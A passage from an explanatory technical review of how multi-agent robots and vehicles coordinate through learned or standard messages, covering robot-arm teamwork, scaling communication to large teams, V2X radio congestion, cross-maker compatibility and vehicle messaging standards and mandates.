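$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s^{\text{all}}_{\text{future}}) \,\|\, p(z \mid o_i, l)\big) + \lVert \hat s^{\text{all}}_{\text{future}} - s^{\text{all}}_{\text{future}} \rVert^2$$

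The first term, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far the prediction $p$ is from the summary $q$. The prediction is based on arm $i$'s image $o_i$ and the instruction $l$, while the summary is based on all the arms' future movements. The second term measures how well a decoder can rebuild those movements, $s$, from $z$ and the arm's current state. After training, each arm uses only the prediction, in effect estimating what a message from its partners would have contained.

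Park and colleagues ran 100 trials of each of six tasks. In the table, "best central method" means the highest score among seven networks that each controlled all the arms together.

| Task | Arms | CLS-DP without $z$ | CLS-DP | Best central method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a barrier | 2 | 14% | 61% | 72% |
| Put food in a pot | 2 | 5% | 43% | 25% |
| Stack two cubes | 2 | 14% | 39% | 6% |
| Align a camera | 3 | 7% | 55% | 29% |
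| Stack three cubes | 3 | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| Take a photo | 4 | 3% | 8% | 11% |

On average, CLS-DP succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 20% for the strongest single central method and 9% without $z$. In the failures without $z$ that Park and colleagues illustrate, one arm lifted before its partner did, so the object fell, two arms collided because they acted in the wrong order, and a barrier tipped over because one side rose faster than the other.

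Better coordination probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The part of CLS-DP that predicts $z$ includes large pretrained image and text networks, which the version without $z$ lacks. Park and colleagues also describe a case where the version without $z$ failed to grab an object even though it didn't need a partner to do so. A success rate of 38% is also far too low for a factory.

In *CHORUS* (June 2026), Doshi, Gao and colleagues tested whether real robots could coordinate without sending each other any data. They started from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and trained it further on 25 to 45 demonstrations per task. Each robot, an arm on a movable base, runs its own copy of the model with its own cameras and a prompt that identifies which robot it is.

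In a task where one robot passes a book to another, CHORUS scored 83%, compared with 61% for a central version that received images from both robots' cameras. Each had 18 runs, with half credit for partial success, so the scores were 15 points and 11, and the difference could be chance. The central version was also at a disadvantage because the original model had trained on cameras from a single robot. The result therefore doesn't show that the extra camera views are useless.

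A clearer difference appeared when the researchers moved the robot holding the book sideways during the handover. The other robot still got the book in 17 of 20 trials when the two robots shared one network trained on both perspectives, but in only 9 of 20 when each robot had a network trained on its own data. Learning both sides of a handover seems to help a robot react to its partner.

CHORUS succeeded in nine of ten runs of a task with three robots, but there was no baseline. One robot opened a door, and the other two carried a laundry basket through it. One of the carriers couldn't see whether the doorway was clear, so it had to judge from its partner's movements when to go. When a robot can't see something but its partner can, the partner's behaviour can thus replace a message about it.

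Doshi and colleagues made coordination without messages easier by choosing demonstrations that kept the relevant partner in view of at least one camera. Their results show that robot arms can coordinate this way when engineers arrange the task for it, but that won't always be possible.

### Arms that write to each other

In *RoCo* (2023), each arm has a language model, and the models exchange messages to divide up the work before proposing rough paths. A conventional central planner then works out exact movements for all the arms so that they don't collide. The system had high success rates on six simulated tasks, and in real-world experiments a person could join the conversation and work with a robot.

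RoCo used language models without further training. RoboTalk (Benhamou Goldfajn and colleagues, September 2026), a successor, trains one model to write messages and choose physical skills, using demonstrations of both. The large gains on kitchen tasks mentioned in the first section came from this combined training, so they don't show how much the messages contributed.

A system can use language to coordinate robot arms without having them exchange messages. *MA-VLA*, the central controller from the first section, includes a planner that splits a job into short instructions for each arm, such as "hold bowl". An engineer can read the instructions, and the arms don't have to reach an agreement.

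*VLA-Fabric* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to learned codes. Every arm has its own complete VLA, and the models influence one another through learned connections while they generate actions. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on teams of three and four arms, in simulation and on physical hardware. They also rebuilt it in a VLA with a different structure, so it doesn't depend on one design. They call the question of how such models should interact "largely unexplored".

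### When is a message worth sending?

Robot arms spend much of their time on work that doesn't involve each other. In *Learning Multi-Arm Manipulation Through Collaborative Teleoperation*, Tung, Wong and colleagues (2020) had people control simulated arms by phone, one arm per person. They found that most tasks required close coordination only at certain moments. When two arms assemble a table, for example, each can put up a column by itself, but they have to lift the tabletop together. In the two tasks that began with separate work, people failed more often during that work than during the joint work that followed.

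Tung and colleagues then trained policies to copy these demonstrations. A central policy received information about all the arms, while each separate policy received only what concerned its own arm. Mixed policies started from one of these designs and used the other to make small corrections. The table shows success rates, and for the mixed policies it gives the better of two versions.

| Task | Arms | Central | Separate | Mixed |
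|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift one cube each | 2 | 38.5% | 84.5% | 89.3% |
| Lift a tray of drinks together | 2 | 70.7% | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| Assemble a table | 2 | 5.2% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Fetch and hand over a hammer | 2 | 16.0% | 24.4% | 31.3% |
| Move a tray and wipe under it | 3 | 83.7% | 50.0% | 94.0% |

In the first row, each arm only had to lift its own cube, so it didn't need information about the other arm. The policy that had this information did much worse than the one that didn't. Tung and colleagues suspect that it learned accidental patterns from a limited number of demonstrations, such as one arm happening to move whenever the other did. A message that an arm doesn't need can therefore make it perform worse, even if the message is correct and arrives on time. In the last row, the arms had to move together for longer, and the central policy did much better than the separate ones.

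These results suggest that robot arms should send each other messages only occasionally. A gate like the one in IC3Net could learn when to send them, or an engineer could choose the moments in advance, such as just before a handover.

Even then, a message has to be worth the wait. Suppose a job takes time $T$ and succeeds with probability $s_0$ without messages, while waiting for a message adds a delay $d$ and raises the probability to $s_1$. The arms complete more jobs per hour with the message if

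$$\frac{s_1}{T+d} > \frac{s_0}{T}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{d}{T} < \frac{s_1}{s_0} - 1.$$

In Kashyap and colleagues' sorting task, the success rate was 85.7% with messages and 26.4% without, so messages would be worth sending even if they tripled the time per box. In their handover under an overhead camera, the rates were 90.6% and 88.3%, which would justify a delay of only 0.26 seconds in a ten-second job, and perhaps none, since the difference may be due to chance. The formula also ignores damage, and a longer delay would be justified if a failure meant a broken part.

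Besides reporting hidden objects, an arm can use messages to share its plans, such as the target it is about to move to, before the other arms can infer them from its movements. In a handover, the receiving arm can then start towards the meeting point before its partner's movement shows where that point is.

But every link can fail, and a slow one can hold up the whole team. Doshi and colleagues point out that a central policy has to wait for the slowest connection each time it collects every robot's camera images, whereas robots that don't exchange messages can each continue at their own pace. If those robots drift too far apart in time, however, they end up in situations that their training didn't cover.

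Watching also isn't precise enough when two grippers must open at the same step. Doshi and colleagues consider central control necessary for such tasks. A factory with one computer and a wired network can easily provide it. Two mobile robots could instead try to agree on a release time by radio, but the faster robots in CHORUS take 30 steps a second, so their clocks would have to be synchronized to within about 33 milliseconds.

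## What breaks when the number of machines grows?

Most experiments so far have involved two to ten machines, but on a busy motorway more than a hundred cars can be within radio range of one another. Methods that work for five machines can fail for a hundred because there are too many possible links between machines, because training doesn't reveal which message helped, or because the radio channel fills up. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

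### Too many links

If each of $N$ agents can send to every other agent, there are $N(N-1)$ possible links, counting each direction separately. At any moment, each link either carries a message or doesn't, so there are $2^{N(N-1)}$ possible patterns of who sends to whom.

| Agents | Possible links | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 10 | 90 | about $10^{27}$ |
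| 100 | 9,900 | about $10^{2980}$ |

Training can't try more than a tiny fraction of these patterns, even for ten agents. If every agent sends to every other agent, there is no pattern to choose, but each receiver has to find the useful message among all the others. CommNet averages the incoming messages, so one car's warning makes up 1/9 of the result in a team of ten and 1/99 in a team of a hundred. TarMAC's attention weights can make the warning count for more, but in the larger team the receiver has to learn to pick it out from 98 other messages.

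A central node needs only one link to and from each agent, but its input grows with the team. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues therefore consider systems with a central relay harder to scale than those where nearby agents communicate directly. The MAPS broadcast contains four numbers no matter how many cars receive it, but the network that produces it has room for only five cars.

### Which message helped?

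A shared reward makes it hard to assign credit for messages, just as it does for actions. Suppose that each of $N$ messages raises or lowers the team's reward by 1, independently and at random. The other $N-1$ messages typically shift the reward by about $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 3 for ten messages and 10 for a hundred. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but measuring one message's effect equally well takes 11 times as many runs with a hundred messages as with ten.

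Backpropagation through the channel, as in DIAL, avoids part of this problem because it improves the content of each message directly. But agents usually learn by trial and error whether to send a message and to whom, and the noise matters most for this kind of learning.

### Why a radio channel fails before it is full

*Congestion Control Mechanisms in IEEE 802.11p and Sidelink C-V2X* (2020) assumes that cars send messages of 300 bytes over a channel 10 MHz wide. A car that sends ten of these a second produces

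$$300 \times 8 \times 10 = 24{,}000 \text{ bits per second},$$

or 24 kbit/s. A channel with a nominal capacity of 6 Mbit/s would be full with 250 cars. (A single uncompressed feature map of 9 MB would occupy it for 12 seconds.)

In practice, messages start to get lost well before that, because nobody assigns the cars their turns. Suppose that a tenth of a second has 250 time slots, each long enough for one message, and every car picks a slot at random. With 125 cars the channel is only half full, but the probability that a given car has its slot to itself is

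$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{250}\right)^{124} \approx 61\%.$$

With 250 cars it is 37%. When two cars transmit in the same slot, receivers may not be able to decode either message.

Real radios do better than this because they listen before sending. *Scalable Cellular V2X Solutions* (Shah, Zaman and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in an early version of C-V2X. Each car tracks which slots were busy during the last second and picks at random from the rest. Two cars that choose at about the same time can still pick the same slot, and because each car keeps its slot for several messages, their messages may collide repeatedly. Listening also fails when two senders are out of each other's range but a car between them can hear both. *An Adaptive Broadcasting Strategy for Efficient Dynamic Mapping in Vehicular Networks* (2019) describes this as the hidden node problem.

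Shah and colleagues simulated a six-lane highway with 83 cars per 100 metres. Cars less than 100 metres apart received over 90% of each other's messages, but at 200 metres they could receive as few as 60%. The test is extreme, since each car has only about seven metres of lane while travelling at 108 km/h. But the same problem arose with early plans for V2V radio, in which each car sent ten messages a second over 150 to 250 metres. *Fairness and Stability Analysis of Congestion Control Schemes in Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks* (2012) reports that this congested the channel when many cars were in range.

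The usual remedy is *congestion control*, in which each car measures how much of the time the channel is busy and sends less often when it is too busy. Gasco, Perrone and colleagues (2026) tested the European standard, which has a target of 62%, in *A Real-Hardware Multi-Instance Evaluation of ETSI DCC*. On the channel above, that is about 3.7 Mbit/s, enough for 155 cars at the full rate. With one car every 30 metres in each lane, 155 cars fill less than 800 metres of a six-lane motorway. With 300 cars in range, each could send only about five messages a second, and a car at 108 km/h would travel almost six metres between messages instead of three.

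In the simulation by Shah and colleagues, sending messages less often raised the share received within 200 metres by up to 50%. Cars can also transmit with less power, but then their messages don't reach as far.

Gasco and colleagues used nine real radios to imitate up to 24 vehicles and added artificial traffic until the channel was saturated. Each radio held messages in a short queue and discarded a message if the queue was full when it arrived or if it had waited 600 milliseconds. A learned policy that uses such a radio may therefore produce a message that the radio discards before transmitting it. Conditions were also easier than on a real road, because all the radios were in one room and could receive each other's signals.

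### Fewer links

The simplest way to reduce the number of links is to let agents send only to their neighbours. If each of 100 agents sends to the four nearest, there are 400 links instead of 9,900. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues note that distant agents' observations are often irrelevant. When they are relevant, they arrive late. In a line of 100 cars where each passes messages only to the next, a warning from the first car takes 99 steps to reach the last.

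Gates like IC3Net's don't limit the total number of messages, so the channel can still overflow if many agents have something to send at once. Gates also tend to stay open when the agents share a goal, because the sender isn't penalized for an unnecessary message. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues confirmed this for IC3Net on their cooperative tasks in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026). A schedule that lets only some agents transmit at each step does limit the total, but an agent with an urgent warning may have to wait its turn.

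Some systems use a hierarchy. In LSC, each agent computes a weight from what it observes, and an agent with no leader in range becomes one if its weight is higher than its neighbours'. The other agents send messages to nearby leaders, the leaders exchange summaries, and each leader reports back. If 100 agents include ten leaders and each of the other 90 agents reports to one leader, this takes 270 messages: 90 to leaders, 90 between leaders and 90 back. However, information passes through up to three links and two summaries, and a whole group depends on its leader.

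*Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ExpoComm, a system that uses a fixed rule to decide who talks to whom instead of learning it. ExpoComm numbers the agents and arranges them in a circle. In one version, each agent always sends to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places further along, so in a team of 100 it has seven partners. A second version reduces communication by having each agent send to just one of these partners per step, taking them in turn, so the team has only 100 links at a time.

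Information still spreads quickly, because any distance is a sum of powers of two. Suppose agent 0 has news for agent 77, which is 1 + 4 + 8 + 64 places away. The news reaches agent 1 in the first step, agent 5 in the third, agent 13 in the fourth and agent 77 in the seventh. In the other steps, the agent holding the news keeps it in memory. News reaches all $N$ agents in about $\log_2 N$ steps, so doubling the team adds only one step.

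To ensure that messages carry such information, Li and colleagues train them to predict the state of the whole environment. They tested ExpoComm with 20 to 100 agents. In a maintenance-planning task with 50 agents, the one-partner version scored 43.8% on a scale based on expert rules, compared with 34.6% for randomly chosen partners and 24.8% without messages. In another task with 100 agents, messages did not help. The one-partner version scored 65.3%, and agents without messages scored 65.6%.

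Because the network is fixed, ExpoComm doesn't give priority to the agents that most need to communicate. A message between two cars about to collide may take several steps to arrive, and by then other agents have mixed their own information into it. Agents are also numbered without regard to location, so on a real road an agent's partner could be out of radio range.

Cutting links also saves less radio time than it seems to. On a shared channel, a message takes the same air time whether one car reads it or a hundred do. With the one-partner version of ExpoComm, all 100 agents still transmit at every step, just as they would if each broadcast to everyone. With fewer links, each receiver has fewer messages to process, but to reduce traffic on the channel, agents have to send less often, send shorter messages or transmit over shorter distances.

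### SCoUT: learned groups and credit for single messages

*SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, March 2026) addresses both the number of links and the credit problem. At every step, each agent chooses what to do, whether to send a message, and which single agent to send it to. Messages arrive one step later.

During training, a grouping network steers the choice of recipient. Every ten steps it does the following:

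1. It describes each agent's situation with 64 numbers.
2. It compares this description with a learned prototype for each group. The more similar they are, the more strongly the agent belongs to that group. Some random noise makes sure that training tries different groupings.
3. It computes an affinity for every pair of agents, $G_{ij} = \sum_g Y_{ig} Y_{jg}$, where $Y_{ig}$ is the degree to which agent $i$ belongs to group $g$.

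Suppose there are two groups. Agent A belongs 90% to the first and 10% to the second, B belongs 80% and 20%, and C belongs 10% and 90%. The affinity between A and B is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, and between A and C it is 0.18. SCoUT multiplies the odds of each recipient by its affinity with the sender. If A's network rates B and C equally, A picks B over C with probability $0.74/0.92$, or about 80%. Agents can still send messages outside their group, but training no longer has to search all the links from scratch at every step.

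To find out what a message was worth, SCoUT removes it and checks what changes. Each agent $j$ has a mailbox $m_j$ that combines all the messages it received in one step. A separate network $V$, which sees the state $s$ of the whole game during training, estimates how much reward will follow given that mailbox. SCoUT then recomputes the mailbox without the message from agent $i$, and the credit for sending it is

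$$A_i = V(s, m_j) - V(s, m_{j \setminus i}).$$

Suppose an agent receives three messages and the estimate is 6.0. The estimate would be 4.5 without the first message, 6.0 without the second and 6.3 without the third. The senders therefore get credits of 1.5, 0 and −0.3, so the first learns to send in such situations and the third learns to stay silent. For the choice of recipient, SCoUT compares the estimated value of sending to the chosen agent with the average over all possible recipients.

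When two messages contain the same warning, the method gives neither sender credit. Removing either message changes nothing because the other remains, but losing both could be disastrous. Vora and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't capture such combined effects. The credits also depend on the accuracy of the network that estimates them.

SCoUT was tested on a pursuit game in which 20 to 100 pursuers chase randomly moving targets on a grid. Each pursuer sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid, and the team catches a target by occupying every free square next to it. There are 8 targets for 20 pursuers and 40 for 100. The table shows the share of targets caught within 500 steps, averaged over 20 test runs.

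| Method | 20 pursuers | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 94% | 93% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| ExpoComm | 86% | 58% | 62% | 72% | 69% |
| SCoUT without message credit | 72% | 18% | 28% | 29% | 58% |
| SCoUT without grouping | 57% | 10% | 14% | 37% | 41% |

SCoUT's results barely change as the team grows. With 100 pursuers, it catches 88% of the targets, compared with 69% for ExpoComm. The share caught falls to 58% without message credit and to 41% without grouping. The version without grouping also lacks the network that estimates rewards group by group, so the groups' effect on messages may account for only part of the drop. Both reduced versions do better with 100 pursuers than with 40, so the number of agents isn't the only thing that makes the game hard.

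The table also doesn't show how much the messages helped, because Vora and colleagues didn't train a version of SCoUT without messages on this game. In a second game, a battle between two teams, SCoUT won every match with up to 100 agents per side, and a method without messages won none. But that method also used a different learning algorithm, so the messages may not explain the difference. ExpoComm won 96% of the battles with 100 agents per side but none with 20, which suggests that this training set-up didn't always suit it.

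Both are grid games, not tests with vehicles or robot arms. The agents move from square to square, and every message arrives intact after exactly one step. Vora and colleagues leave continuous movement and limits on communication to future work.

Parts of SCoUT's design would also be awkward on a road. In the pursuit game, SCoUT uses half as many groups as there are targets, but nobody knows in advance how many conflicts a junction will have. After training, the agents no longer need the grouping network, but each still picks its recipient from a fixed list with one entry per agent, so a team trained with 100 agents has no entry for a newcomer. ExpoComm's numbering rule, by contrast, works for any number of agents, and Li and colleagues successfully moved trained agents into larger teams.

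### What the tests leave out

Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues list the conditions under which researchers have tested eleven methods based on graph networks, not including ExpoComm or SCoUT. None of these tests used more than 60 agents. Seven of the methods were tested with a limited communication range, but only one, HetNet, with limited bandwidth. Two were tested with noisy messages, and one of these, MAGEC, also with lost messages.

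The tests also rarely combined difficult conditions with large teams. HetNet's largest test had ten agents, MAGEC's had six, and HetGPPO's, the other with noisy messages, had two. The tests with 50 or 60 agents limited communication range but not bandwidth, and had no noise or lost messages. A real road would combine all these conditions, with cars from several makers whose networks never trained together.

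### Learning to send less

Shorter messages use less air time, but in many systems they also make the agents worse at choosing actions. CommNet's agents, for example, base their actions on the same list of numbers that they send. If the channel allows only four numbers per message, each agent has only four numbers to base its action on.

In May 2026, Canesse and colleagues presented SLIM, which separates the length of an agent's messages from the amount of detail it keeps for itself. Each agent turns its observation into a long list of numbers, which a separate small network compresses into a message of any chosen length. The agent's own policy uses the full list, along with a summary of the messages from other agents. In tasks where old information stays useful, agents also keep past messages and can look back at them.

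To compare systems fairly, Canesse and colleagues gave each one the same budget $\beta$:

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the share of the team that each agent sends to, $k$ is the number of rounds per step, and $d$ is the number of values in a message. With a budget of 64, an agent can send 64 values to everyone once, or 64 values to half the team twice.

With this budget, SLIM succeeded in 99.3% of runs on the easy version of the traffic junction and 97.2% on the medium one. CommFormer, which learns its links, reached 84.5% and 96.0%, and TarMAC reached 65.5% and 71.0%. Canesse and colleagues then cut the budget in steps from 64 to 1. SLIM's success rate at the junction fell only slightly, while most of the other systems got much worse.

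In another task, agents that couldn't see one another had to reach their own goals without colliding. With four agents, SLIM earned a reward of 0.81 and TarMAC 0.64. With 20 agents, SLIM earned 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02. TarMAC also separates message from policy, so that separation can't explain the gap. A more likely cause is that TarMAC's messages arrive one step late, or that the two systems were trained differently.

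It isn't clear how much SLIM's short messages would help on a real radio. At four bytes per number, even the largest budget is 256 bytes, less than an ordinary 300-byte safety message. Cutting the budget to four bytes would save less than it appears to, because every message needs a header, which the budget doesn't include. The budget is per agent, so the total load still grows with the team. Canesse and colleagues state that they didn't model delays, lost messages or competition for the channel.

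Learned messages can fall short even when there is enough bandwidth. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (September 2026), Chauhan and Bera had two simulated arms move a bar together to one of four targets. One arm couldn't see the target or the bar. The other could send it two bits per decision, just enough to name the target. The arms succeeded 94% of the time with a hand-designed code, 56% with a learned code, and 49% without messages. The difference between the last two is within the noise, even with 25 training runs each.

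Both codes had two bits, so the learned one didn't fail for lack of bandwidth. Chauhan and Bera then repeated the training with a receiver that had already learned to read the hand-designed code, and success rose to 86%. The networks could use a code once they had one, but they often failed to find one by trial and error. In a task where a ground vehicle depended entirely on a drone for directions, learned messages worked 98% of the time. Perhaps the arms had less to gain from developing a code because they could already succeed half the time without one. Since learning a code was difficult even with two agents, some failures in large teams may have little to do with their size.

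## Can machines from different makers understand each other?

Agents that find a code share it only with the partners they trained with, but a car on a public road keeps meeting cars from other makers. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they get a reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

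Agents that train together settle on one of the levers with a reward of 1, say the fourth. Another pair that trains separately in the same way may settle on the seventh. If agents from different pairs then play together, they match about one time in nine and get an average reward of 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the odd lever. But agents that train together learn to avoid it, because they can agree on any lever and do better with one that gives 1.

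*Zero-shot coordination* means working with a separately trained partner at the first meeting. The designers may agree on a training method in advance, but not on the strategies it produces. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from several firms that meet in new traffic situations every day.

The meaning of a learned message is arbitrary, like the choice between equally good levers. Suppose two makers each train their cars to use one bit at a crossing. In one maker's code, 1 means "I am going". In the other's, it is equally likely to mean "I am going" or "I am waiting". Cars with the same code always succeed, but cars with opposite codes always fail, because both go when one announces it is going and both wait when one announces it is waiting. Averaged over many pairs of makers, the success rate is 50%, no better than if each car tossed a coin and sent no message. With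 ten symbols for ten meanings, there are 3.6 million equally good codes.

### Training for strangers

Hu and colleagues tested how well separately trained agents play together in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents scored 23.97 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted at a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as a request to play the second.

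Their remedy, *other-play*, trains each agent with a partner whose labels the program shuffles at random:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

$J$ is the expected reward, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two agents' policies, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, a relabelling $\phi$ can swap any of the nine levers with a reward of 1, so an agent that picks the fourth lever matches its partner's choice only one time in nine. No relabelling can move the one lever with a different reward, so the agents learn to choose it. In Hanabi, where $\phi$ shuffles the colours, other-play raised agents' score with partners they had not trained with from 2.52 to 15.32. The best version, which also trained agents to predict which cards were playable, reached 22.07.

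*OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that other-play needs a list of the relabellings in advance, and nobody has such a list for road traffic. Agents also need a rule for choosing among strategies that are equally good even after relabelling, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) supplies one.

A more basic limit for cars is that other-play can't give strangers a shared code, though it can help them avoid depending on an arbitrary one. If training swaps the partner's 0s and 1s at random, a single bit carries no information, so the agents learn to do without it. They can still use differences that both can see, such as which car arrived first.

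As an alternative, Hu and colleagues tried training Hanabi agents with a larger group of partners, but the agents didn't play well with strangers. In the lever game this approach would have to fail, because a group that trains together also settles on a lever of its own.

### Feature maps that don't match

The same problem affects cars that share what they see. Each perception network learns its own way of describing the road in numbers, so a receiver may misread a feature map from a different network when fusing it with its own.

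Two networks can fail to understand each other even when they share a design. In *HyDRA*, Song, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained two copies of one design on the same data, one together with the receiver and the other separately. The receiver's detector could read the first copy's feature maps but almost nothing in the second's. On V2X-Real, the receiver scored an average precision of 0.364 when it fused feature maps from one matching partner and two that didn't match, and 0.413 with lists of objects. In a companion experiment, the same car scored 0.385 without partners, so the mismatched maps seem to have cancelled the whole benefit of sharing. The separately trained copy had also learned to work alone, while the other had learned to cooperate, so it is unclear how much two otherwise identical training runs would diverge.

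HyDRA tests whether each new partner is compatible. The partner sends both its feature map and its list of objects. The receiver runs its own detector on the map and compares the result with the list. If they agree, it fuses the partner's feature maps from then on, and otherwise it uses the lists. The test runs for at most ten frames and takes 9.4 milliseconds per partner in each frame. Choosing separately for each partner raised the score to 0.477.

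A software update can cause a mismatch too. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies this within a single car, where a new perception network no longer fits the modules that read its output. Engineers can retrain those modules or "stitch" the parts together with a small converting layer. If the modules that read the output are in other makers' cars, the engineers who release the update can't do either.

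### Translators and common formats

A *translator* is a network that turns one model's feature maps into another's. To train it, engineers run both models on the same scene and adjust the translator until its output resembles the second model's map. This works well for two models, but 20 models need $20 \times 19 = 380$ translators, one for each direction between each pair. *You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* (2025) calls it impractical for a car to keep a translator for every possible partner and proposes that cars adapt to each other when they meet.

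With a common format, each model needs one translator into the format and one out of it, so 20 models need 40 translators. *STAMP* (2025) works this way and takes its format from the feature maps of one chosen model. *NegoCollab* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an extra network to blend the feature maps of several models into a format that suits all of them. It compares the approaches on V2V4Real, a set of real recordings, using two cars with different lidar networks.

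| How the cars share | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.504 |
| A translator for each pair of models | 0.598–0.613 |
| Common format taken from one model | 0.466–0.485 |
| Common format blended from several models | 0.605 |

Sharing messages in a badly chosen format can be worse than not sharing them at all. All four methods that copied their format from one model, including STAMP, scored lower than a car working alone.

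The blended format reduced accuracy only slightly. In simulation, lidar cars scored 0.93 to 0.95 when they shared with cars of the same kind and 0.91 when two kinds shared through the blended format. A car alone scored 0.79. When four models took part at once, two of them with cameras, the blended format scored 0.745. Translators for each pair scored 0.49 to 0.51, barely better than the 0.48 without sharing. But Shao and colleagues note that their format is fixed once training ends, and that models that join later lose more information in translation.

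In March 2026, Wang, Xu and Tan (2026), in *GT-Space*, proposed a format that doesn't come from any maker's network. They encode the true position, size and type of every labelled object in a scene as a feature map $F_{GT}$, then train an adapter $\eta$ for each model to minimise

$$\lVert F_{GT} - \eta(F_a) \rVert,$$

where $F_a$ is the model's own map. In simulation, a lidar car that shared this way with three other models scored 0.892, compared with 0.738 alone. Without the adapters it scored 0.791, less than the 0.818 it reached with plain lists of objects.

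GT-Space also trains its map-fusion network on every pair of models, a form of training with varied partners. Without this pairwise training, the score fell to 0.845. A new model still needs a trained adapter, though, and every car has to use the same fusion network.

A third approach, *INTACT* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026), avoids translating whole maps. The receiver requests features only for places where it detects a possible object or has little evidence. Partners send those features, which amount to about a sixteenth of the data in a full map. Li and colleagues report that new partners can join without further training. But the replies are still pieces of the partners' own feature maps, so the receiver has to be able to compare them with one another.

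All these remedies need cooperation between competitors. An engineer training a translator needs both models, or at least their outputs for the same scenes. *Faster-HEAL* (2026) raises a similar concern about an earlier method, which has to retrain part of each newcomer's network and so may expose private data.

### What vehicles send today

Vehicles on public roads use hand-designed messages with fields that standards bodies publish. The most common in North America is the *basic safety message*, which the engineering association SAE International defines in its J2735 standard. A car normally sends this message ten times a second, giving its position, speed, heading, acceleration, steering angle, brake status and size.

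The European counterpart is the *cooperative awareness message* of the standards institute ETSI. Its content is similar, but its rate depends on how the car moves. A car sends a new message when it has travelled more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s or turned by more than 4° since the last one, with a minimum of one message a second and a maximum of ten. A car moving at a steady 50 km/h sends about three a second. A separate European message warns of events such as an accident or a slippery road.

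These messages describe the sender, so a car or roadside unit needs a shared-object message to report a pedestrian behind a parked van. SAE's version is the *sensor data sharing message*, defined in J3224, and ETSI's is the *collective perception message*. Both are lists of detected objects, like those shared in late fusion.

None of this settles who goes first. Another SAE standard, J3216, distinguishes four classes of cooperation:

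- **Class A:** vehicles share their status and what they detect.
- **Class B:** they also share what they intend to do.
- **Class C:** they negotiate until they agree on a plan.
- **Class D:** one participant gives instructions that others follow.

J3216 defines these terms but doesn't specify the exact format of a message. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a Class B message built for 1:15-scale model cars. Each car sends the time and its identity, position, heading, speed and planned path ten times a second. The roadside unit can also send each car a target speed. Bae and colleagues knew of no standard message set for a roadside unit to broadcast such information about itself, so they designed their own.

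A shared message format also doesn't help if the radios differ. DSRC is based on Wi-Fi and C-V2X on mobile phone technology, so neither can receive the other's signals.

### Who requires cars to send them?

In January 2017, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed requiring V2V radios in all new cars and light trucks, but it withdrew the proposal in November 2023. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission opened 45 MHz of the 75 MHz vehicle radio band to Wi-Fi and similar uses, leaving 30 MHz for vehicles. In 2024, it adopted final rules that assign those 30 MHz to C-V2X and phase out DSRC.

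The European Union hasn't required V2V either. In 2019 its member states rejected draft rules that would have favoured the Wi-Fi-based radio, and carmakers can choose either kind. Volkswagen began fitting the Wi-Fi-based kind in its Golf that year. China chose C-V2X early and reserved 20 MHz for it in 2018. Its government has since promoted the technology through pilot projects, and in 2024 selected 20 cities for trials that connect vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud computers.

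India may be the first of these to require V2V in every new vehicle. Its transport ministry published a draft rule on 3 August 2026, according to IANS's *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions* (2026). Business Standard's *What is V2V, India's connected vehicle system to make roads safer* reports that the rule would apply to two- and three-wheelers, passenger vehicles and goods vehicles built from 1 October 2028. Vehicles that have V2V before then, from October 2027, would have to meet a new Indian standard, AIS-230. They would broadcast their speed, position, acceleration and direction by C-V2X on a licence-free 50 MHz band.

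The V2V requirement still needs public consultation and final notification, according to Financial Express' *MoRTH proposes mandatory emergency braking for all cars from October 2032*, which reports on a later set of proposals. The Indian standard mainly covers warnings, such as an alert that a vehicle ahead is braking hard, and doesn't have vehicles negotiate with each other.

Even a final rule would take years to have much effect, because it would cover only new vehicles and a message needs both a sender and a receiver. If a share $p$ of vehicles has V2V, both vehicles have it in only a share $p^2$ of encounters, which is 1% when a tenth of vehicles are equipped and 25% when half are.

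### A learned planner that reads standard messages

A car can use a neural network to interpret a message that engineers designed. In June 2026, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniV2X*, presented a planner that works this way. Its inputs are images from the car's front camera, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the objects in a roadside unit's sensor data sharing messages. It receives 13 numbers per object:

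- three for position and three for size
- two for heading and two for velocity
- three that mark the object as a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.

A small network encodes these numbers, and the planner learns from recorded drives how much attention to give each object when generating the car's path. The roadside unit can use any detector, because the planner never receives the detector's feature maps.

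The messages need very little bandwidth. With at most 16 objects, 44 bytes per object and two messages a second, they take

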